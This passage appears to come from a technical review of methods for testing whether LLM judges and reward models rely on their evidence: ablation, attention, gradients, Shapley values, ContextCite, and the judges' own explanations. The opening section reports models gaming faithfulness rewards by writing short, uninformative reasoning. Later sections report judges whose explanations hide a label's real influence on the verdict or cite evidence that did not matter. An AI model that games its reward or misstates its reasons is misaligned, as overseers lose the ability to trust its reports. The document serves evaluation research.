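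| Reward added to correct answers | Average length of reasoning, tokens | Informative steps | Accuracy on unfamiliar tasks |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1,890 | 52% | 41.8% |
| Answer changes when the reasoning is cut short | 350 | 41% | 34.2% |
| Answer becomes less likely when the reasoning is cut short | 316 | 31% | 34.2% |
| Answer becomes less likely when the steps are scrambled | 1,762 | 54% | 46.8% |

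A model that writes little useful reasoning has to guess more, so its answer changes easily when the reasoning is cut. Rewarding sensitivity to inserted errors lowered the share of responses with signs of self-correction from 18% to 12%, probably because a model that corrects inserted errors keeps its answer and loses the reward. Accuracy on unfamiliar tasks still rose slightly, to 43.0%.

The researchers' own method scrambles the order of the steps but keeps their content. It avoided these problems but had others. The model became more likely to adopt a suggested answer, with a score of 0.218 compared with 0.139 for training on correct answers alone, and it declined fewer unanswerable questions. Another problem is that a frozen copy of the original model calculates the reward, so the reward measures how much the order affects that copy, not the model in training.

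Another option is to reward correct answers as usual but choose cases that the model cannot answer without the evidence. Ye and colleagues did this with their pairs of plots. A 7-billion-parameter model improved from 42.5% to 87.5% accuracy on new plots with more points than any in training. After 30 training steps it had gained about 32 points on average over four runs, while models trained with grey images in place of the plots had gained nothing. Adding captions that often gave away the answer cut the gain by nearly two thirds, even though the model earned almost the same reward in training.

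The equivalent for a grader would be to reward correct verdicts on two-sided cases, where changing verdicts at random earns no more reward than ignoring the evidence. As with REAL, which learned from deleted passages, the developer should also test the grader with a different ablation from the one used in training.

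## Attention, attribution scores and stated reasons compared with ablation

Removing a whole document shows whether a grader's verdict depends on the document, but not which sentence mattered. Attribution methods try to identify the sentence by giving each part of the input a share of the credit for one output. A tester can also read the grader's explanation. Ablation can check both the attribution scores and the explanation. If one passage settled the verdict, deleting it and any other passage that gives the same fact should usually change the verdict.

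### Attention weights

Language models process text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words. In each layer, an attention mechanism updates a token by mixing in information from other tokens, in proportions set by attention weights that add up to 1. These weights explain a grader's verdict only if they predict how the verdict changes when the evidence changes, even if a heat map of them over a source document looks like a record of what the grader read.

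Jain and Wallace (2019), in *Attention is not Explanation*, tested this prediction on recurrent networks, an older design that reads text word by word. One network rated a film review as negative, with much of its attention on the word "waste". The researchers moved the attention to other words, including "was", without changing the rest of the network, and the rating stayed the same. They also compared the attention on each word with the effect of deleting it. The average rank correlation ranged from 0.05 to 0.44 across their datasets, where 1 would mean that both measures ranked the words in the same order. One likely reason is that such a network's representation of each word already contains information from the surrounding words when the network applies attention.

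Wiegreffe and Pinter (2019), in *Attention is not not Explanation*, replied that the conclusion depends on what counts as an explanation, and that a fair test has to consider the whole model, not just its attention weights. They too found alternative weights that gave the same predictions, but those weights did poorly in a simple diagnostic test, so they argued that the earlier results did not rule out attention as an explanation. *The elephant in the interpretability room* (2020) asked why anyone who wants to know which words mattered should use attention when other methods calculate exactly that.

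The amount of attention also depends on how the tester counts it. *Look on Demand* (2026) measured attention in LLaVA-1.6-7B, a vision-language model. The average text token received far more attention than the average image token. But there were many more image tokens, so the image received more total attention in the early layers, and the text received more only in later layers. Anyone who claims that a judge gives little attention to an image should therefore state which layers they measured and whether the figure is a total or an average per token.

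### Gradients

A gradient measures how fast the score changes when the numerical representation of a token changes slightly. *Unlocking Token Rewards via Training-Free Reward Attribution* (2026) uses gradients to divide a process reward model's score among the tokens of a response. It defines a token's attribution as the reward lost when a padding token, which carries no content, takes its place. Calculating this exactly would take a separate run for every token, so the method estimates it from gradients. The usual estimate of this kind is

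R(original) − R(token i replaced) ≈ (eᵢ − e₀) · ∂R/∂eᵢ,

where R is the reward, eᵢ is the representation of token i and e₀ is that of the padding token. The same calculation works for tokens in the evidence.

The estimate assumes that the slope is constant from the real token to the padding token. If a judge gives a 99.9% probability that a document supports a claim, small changes to the document barely move that probability. The gradient is therefore close to zero, even if deleting the document would reverse the verdict. GradientSHAP reduces this problem by averaging gradients at points between a baseline input and the real one. According to *Scaling Vision Models Does Not Consistently Improve Localisation-Based Explanation Quality* (2026), the method still assumes that the features are independent and that the model behaves roughly linearly between the two inputs.

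### Two passages that each settle the verdict

Leave-one-out deletes one part of the evidence at a time and records how much the score falls. It fails when two parts contain the same fact. Suppose a judge has to decide whether a summary gives the right date, and passages A and B both state the date. The judge accepts the summary (a score of 1) when given at least one of the passages and rejects it (0) when given neither, so deleting only one passage doesn't lower the score.

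If either passage A or passage B is enough for the judge to give a score of 1, deleting only one of them leaves the score unchanged. Leave-one-out ablation therefore gives neither passage any credit, which suggests that the judge used neither, although deleting both lowers the score from 1 to 0.

Shapley values, which come from the theory of cooperative games, avoid this by adding the passages one at a time in every possible order. A passage's value is the average rise in the score when it arrives. If A comes first, it raises the score from 0 to 1. If it comes second, the score is already 1 and A adds nothing. The average is

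½(1 − 0) + ½(1 − 1) = ½,

and B gets the same. The two values add up to 1, the full effect of having both passages.

Shapley values also can't always distinguish between different ways of using the evidence. Suppose instead that the judge needs both passages, because A gives the day and B gives the month. Each passage now adds 0 when it comes first and 1 when it comes second, so each again gets ½.

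| | Either passage is enough | Both passages are necessary |
|---|---|---|
| Leave-one-out, each passage | 0 | 1 |
| Shapley value, each passage | ½ | ½ |
| Fall in score when both go | 1 | 1 |

The judge's four scores (with both passages, with A alone, with B alone and with neither) distinguish the two situations, although no single row of the table does. An exact Shapley calculation already requires all four runs, so the tester can report the four scores along with the Shapley values.

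As the number of parts grows, exact values soon take too many runs to compute. *Learning Explainable Dense Reward Shapes via Bayesian Optimization* (2025) uses the example of a reward model scoring the sentence "I like apples". Three tokens have eight masked versions, and k tokens have 2ᵏ, so 20 passages would require over a million runs. Many masked versions are also unlike anything the reward model normally receives.

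### ContextCite

Cohen-Wang, Shah and colleagues (2024), in *ContextCite*, estimate the credit for each sentence from a small number of random deletions. The method has four steps:

1. Split the context into sentences.
2. Delete a random subset of them, keeping each sentence with a probability of one half, and record the model's probability of producing its original output. Repeat this with other random subsets.
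3. Convert each probability p into log odds, log(p / (1 − p)), which a linear formula can predict more naturally.
4. Fit a linear regression that predicts the log odds from which sentences were present. Each sentence's weight is its attribution score.

The regression is a LASSO, which sets most small weights to zero. This suits the task because a typical statement depends on only a few sentences. In one example, 32 deletions were enough for a context of 98 sentences, whereas leave-one-out would have needed 98. *TokenShapley* (2025) notes that ContextCite requires a lot of computation to score every token.

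Cohen-Wang and colleagues developed the method for generated answers. A verdict is also generated text, so a tester can use the method on any judge that exposes its probabilities. For a reward model, the regression can predict the score directly.

ContextCite distinguishes the sources that cause a model to make a statement from the sources that support the statement. If a judge misreads a sentence and reaches a wrong verdict, a search for support may find nothing, but ContextCite should identify that sentence. When no sentence gets any credit, the paper takes this as a sign that the model used stored knowledge.

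Repeated facts can produce the same reading. If each of n passages is enough to settle the verdict, deleting one changes the verdict only when all the others are missing. Under random deletion this happens with probability 1/2ⁿ⁻¹, which is also the weight each passage gets in an ordinary linear regression on a score of 0 or 1. With two passages the weight is ½, the same as the Shapley value. With five it is about 0.06, compared with a Shapley value of 0.2, and a LASSO may well shrink the weight to zero. The tester should delete all the evidence at once before concluding that a judge relied on memory.

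The standard check on an attribution method is to delete the parts with the highest attribution scores and measure how much the output changes. Deleting random parts of the same size is a useful control. *A Four-Axis Trustworthiness Benchmark for LLM-as-Judge in Principle-Based Regulation* (2026) reports both tests on two simple scorers that compare a case with stored examples. For a keyword-based scorer, deleting the example with the highest attribution score moved the output ten times as far as deleting a random one, but changed only 4% of verdicts. For a scorer based on text similarity, it moved the output 2.3 times as far as a random deletion and changed no verdicts. The attributions ranked the examples correctly, but a single example rarely decided a verdict.

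### Credit inside the grader

Researchers also apply attribution to the internal components of graders, and can compare the scores with the effect of disabling or replacing a component. The results show how attribution can fail, though they don't measure how well it works on documents or images.

A reward model's score is a sum of direct contributions from its layers, so each contribution is easy to calculate. *reward-lens* (Nadaf, 2026) calculated them for two reward models, then replaced each component's activity with its activity on the other response in the preference pair. The rank correlation between a component's contribution and the effect of replacing it averaged −0.256 for one model and −0.027 for the other. Nadaf attributes this mismatch partly to redundancy. The last layers contribute most to the score, but other paths can compensate when one of them changes, much as passage B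 compensates for the loss of A. Each average comes from only three preference pairs, so the exact figures are unreliable. Attribution is appealing because it is much faster. The contributions took about 10 seconds per pair to calculate, while the replacements took about 30 minutes.

A larger study, *Opening LLM Judges* (Mukherjee and Sitaram, 2026), compared a similar attribution method with the effect of disabling components in 41 judges and found a weak positive rank correlation (0.31). In its analysis of biased verdicts, 82% of the effect passed through other components, and a method that counts only direct contributions cannot detect that part.

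Mukherjee and Sitaram also distinguish three claims: that information is present in a judge's activations, that changing those activations changes the verdict, and that the judge used the information to reach its verdict. On a benchmark where the better-looking answer is the worse one, 50 judges agreed with human labels only 45.6% of the time. A small classifier trained on the same judges' activations reached 84.6%, which fell to 68.6% after the researchers removed the influence of length and other surface features. The activations therefore contained information about the right answer even though the judges often gave the wrong one. Similarly, a classifier might recover a document's contents from a judge's activations even when the verdict does not depend on the document.

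### Attention and masking in one reward model

Dou, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Lost in the Context*, used both attention measurements and masking to study a reward model. They trained Llama 3.1 8B on HH-RLHF, a dataset of human preferences between an assistant's replies. The evidence is the context, meaning the conversation so far and the user's latest message. They measured how the model divided its attention in seven groups of layers.

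| Part of the input | Share of attention, lowest to highest group of layers |
|---|---|
| Markers for the start and end of text | about 60% to 89% |
| Context | about 5% to 22% |
| Response | about 6% to 20% |

Dou and colleagues conclude that the model pays too little attention to the context and relies mainly on the response. The attention figures don't support the claim that it relies mainly on the response, because the context received more attention than the response in most groups of layers. The model must still be using the response, since only the response differs between the two inputs in a preference pair, so a small share of attention is evidently enough to determine the score.

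The researchers then removed a growing part of the context, starting from the beginning, and measured accuracy on preference pairs.

| Context removed | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| None | 72.0% |
| First 50% | 71.9% |
| First 90% | 68.5% |
| First 97% | 61.8% |

The model lost only 3.5 points when the researchers cut the first 90% of the context. They take this as evidence that it had learned to judge the response alone, but the text that matters tends to be at the end. When they divided longer contexts into ten equal segments and had GPT-4o judge whether each one was relevant to the quality of the responses, relevant segments appeared throughout, but most often near the end. In a 300-token conversation, the last tenth is 30 tokens, which is enough for the user's final question.

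The last step in the table supports this reading. Going from 90% to 97% of the context removed lowered performance by 6.6 points, nearly twice the drop from removing the first 90%. The model therefore uses the context, particularly the end of it. A fairer test would compare removing only the segments marked as relevant with removing the same amount of irrelevant text.

The test on the RPR dataset is better evidence that the model neglects context. The dataset pairs the same question and responses with two scenarios that call for opposite preferences. The reward model preferred the same response in both scenarios in 81% of cases. However, it had trained on general preferences, where such scenarios may seldom decide which response is better.

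The researchers also edited a few conversations by hand. In one, a user asks for tips on switching to a plant-based diet, and a response that recommends preparing meals in advance received a reward of 3.06. When they changed the conversation so that the user wanted tips on reducing environmental impact, the same response still received 2.91. In another, a user asks for laptops for office work and the response lists gaming laptops. When they shortened the final request to "a few more laptops", the reward rose from 1.52 to 2.36, even though earlier messages still said that the user needed a laptop for work and browsing. The model used the context in this case, but it apparently gave the last message too much weight and the earlier ones too little.

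### Training a reward model to attend to its context

Dou and colleagues' repair, AttnRM, adds attention to the training objective. A language model first marks the relevant segments of each context. Training then maximises

preference term + b × attention strength − c × unevenness,

where b and c are constants. The preference term is the usual training objective for reward models. Attention strength is the average attention score of the relevant tokens across all layers. The unevenness penalty stops the model from raising that average by concentrating on a few tokens.

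GPT-4o compared the outputs of a policy trained with AttnRM and one trained with an ordinary reward model. The AttnRM policy won 62% of comparisons and lost 29% on summaries, won 38% and lost 22% on helpfulness, and won 36% and lost 20% on harmlessness. The rest were ties. On four sets of preferences unlike the training data, average accuracy rose from 58.8% to 60.7% with AttnRM. On familiar prompts, the AttnRM policy won 63.8% of the comparisons that were not ties. This fell to 54.7% without the reward for attention strength and to 56.1% without the unevenness penalty.

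In the edited conversation about diet, AttnRM's reward fell from 2.89 to 1.57, while the ordinary model's reward barely changed. This suggests that AttnRM uses the context better, but it is a single example. A tester would need to compare the two reward models on many such edits, or on the RPR cases. AttnRM's attention can no longer serve as evidence that it uses the context, because training rewarded high attention whether or not it improved the model's scores.

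### The grader's own explanation

A judge's explanation is the easiest account of its verdict to obtain, since many judges already write one. To be reliable, the explanation must mention what influenced the verdict and leave out what did not.

In *The Silent Judge*, Marioriyad, Rohban and Soleymani Baghshah (2025) added irrelevant labels to pairs of responses to test whether model judges would mention them in their explanations. On 100 pairs of answers to everyday questions, GPT-4o chose the first answer 72% of the time when the labels dated it to 2025 and the second to 1950. When the labels were swapped, it chose the first answer 42% of the time, so at least 30 of the 100 verdicts changed. For Gemini 2.5 Flash, the difference was 16 points. None of the explanations in the study mentioned the labels, and the judges instead cited qualities such as clarity and completeness. The prompt asked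 for the verdict before the reason, so the reason could not have influenced the verdict.

An explanation can also change when the verdict does not. In *Faithful or Fabricated?*, Tapwal, Kumar and Maple (2026) had judges compare two summaries with no labels, with correct labels naming the kind of system that wrote each, or with those labels reversed. When the verdict stayed the same, they measured how far the explanation moved towards the labels. The labels substantially affected both verdicts and explanations.

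Making the judge write its reasons before scoring reduced these effects. The judge notes how each summary does on each criterion, quoting the source, and cannot edit the notes afterwards. It then scores the summaries from the notes alone. The scores therefore depend on the notes, but the notes may still be inaccurate. Kumar and colleagues had a similar concern about judges whose image descriptions fit their verdicts without depending on the image.

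### Explanations that cite a picture

*MM-SCALE* (Park, Deng and colleagues, 2026) tested for the opposite fault, where an explanation cites evidence that made no difference. Its benchmark has 8,444 images and 21,977 written descriptions of actions. Models rate from 1 to 5 how morally acceptable each action is in the situation shown. In one example, someone who feels overheated accepts an opened bottle of water from an older stranger. This sounds risky, but the picture shows a concerned adult in a public place in daylight, and people rated the action as neutral.

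Three people rated each action and said whether their judgment depended on the text, the image or both. The majority chose the text for 18% of the actions, the image for 47% and both for 35%. The researchers then asked vision-language models to explain their ratings. GPT-4o used each explanation to decide which source the rating depended on. Merely describing the picture did not count as depending on it. People agreed with GPT-4o's labels on 71.5% of a sample of 200.

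When people had needed the image, between 54% and 79% of the models' explanations relied only on the text or on nothing specific. Claude Opus 4.7 had the highest percentage, although it almost never invented visual details.

The researchers then removed whichever source the explanation relied on, replacing images with a grey image and action descriptions with a generic placeholder, and asked for a new rating. The table gives the percentage of ratings that changed by at least one point.

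| Model | Explanation depends on the text; text replaced | Explanation depends on the image; image replaced | Explanation depends on both; either replacement moves the rating |
|---|---|---|---|
| LLaVA-OneVision | 48.6 | 43.5 | 67.3 |
| Qwen2-VL | 66.1 | 35.0 | 76.3 |
| Qwen2.5-VL | 61.7 | 32.2 | 64.5 |
| Qwen3-VL | 63.2 | 31.1 | 78.5 |
| GPT-5.2 | 62.3 | 40.4 | 70.3 |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 63.1 | 34.5 | 78.8 |
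| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 61.3 | 42.7 | 72.6 |

When an explanation depended on the image, replacing the image left the rating unchanged in 57% to 69% of cases. Some of the changes in the remaining cases may be only noise.

The other two columns are harder to interpret. Replacing the text removes the description of the action that the model is rating, as well as evidence about it, so a large effect is unsurprising. The last column counts a case if either of two replacements moves the rating, so each rating has two chances to move. If the two replacements acted independently at GPT-5.2's rates of 62.3% and 40.4%, at least one would move the rating in about 78% of cases, more than the 70.3% observed. The high figures therefore don't show that these ratings depend more strongly on the evidence.

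Park and colleagues say their results measure sensitivity to the input and are not causal evidence of what a model relies on internally, partly because a grey picture or a placeholder is itself an unfamiliar input. An edited picture that reverses the correct rating would avoid that problem. In the bottle of water example, the edited picture could show the stranger slipping something into the bottle.

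### Choosing a method

Attribution is most useful for deciding what to ablate. If a judge has 50 passages, a tester can use ContextCite to choose three to delete or edit, then see whether the verdict depends on them. The judge's explanation can also guide this choice when the tester has no access to the judge's probabilities. The resource requirements below don't include the repeated runs needed to measure the noise floor.

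| Method | Access needed | Cost per case | Question it answers | Characteristic error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Removal | Control of the input, and the verdict | One extra run | Does the verdict change without the evidence? | The grader reacts to an unusual input, or the response repeats the evidence |
| Swap | The same, plus evidence from other cases | One extra run per donor | Does the verdict depend on having this case's evidence? | The donor supports the same verdict, or its topic gives the swap away |
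| Edit | The same, plus a way to make and check edits | One extra run and the work of editing | Does the verdict follow a particular fact? | Traces of the old fact remain, or the new text makes no sense |
| Attention and gradients | The model's internals | One run, plus a gradient calculation if needed | Where does attention go, or which small changes would move the score? | A part gets a high score although deleting it changes nothing, or the reverse |
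| Leave-one-out, Shapley values and ContextCite | Control of the input, and a score or probability | One run per part for leave-one-out, 2ᵏ for exact Shapley values, often dozens for ContextCite | Which parts of the evidence move the score? | Repeated facts get too little credit |
| Stated reasons | The judge's written explanation | Little or nothing | How does the judge justify its verdict? | The explanation omits real influences or cites evidence that made no difference |
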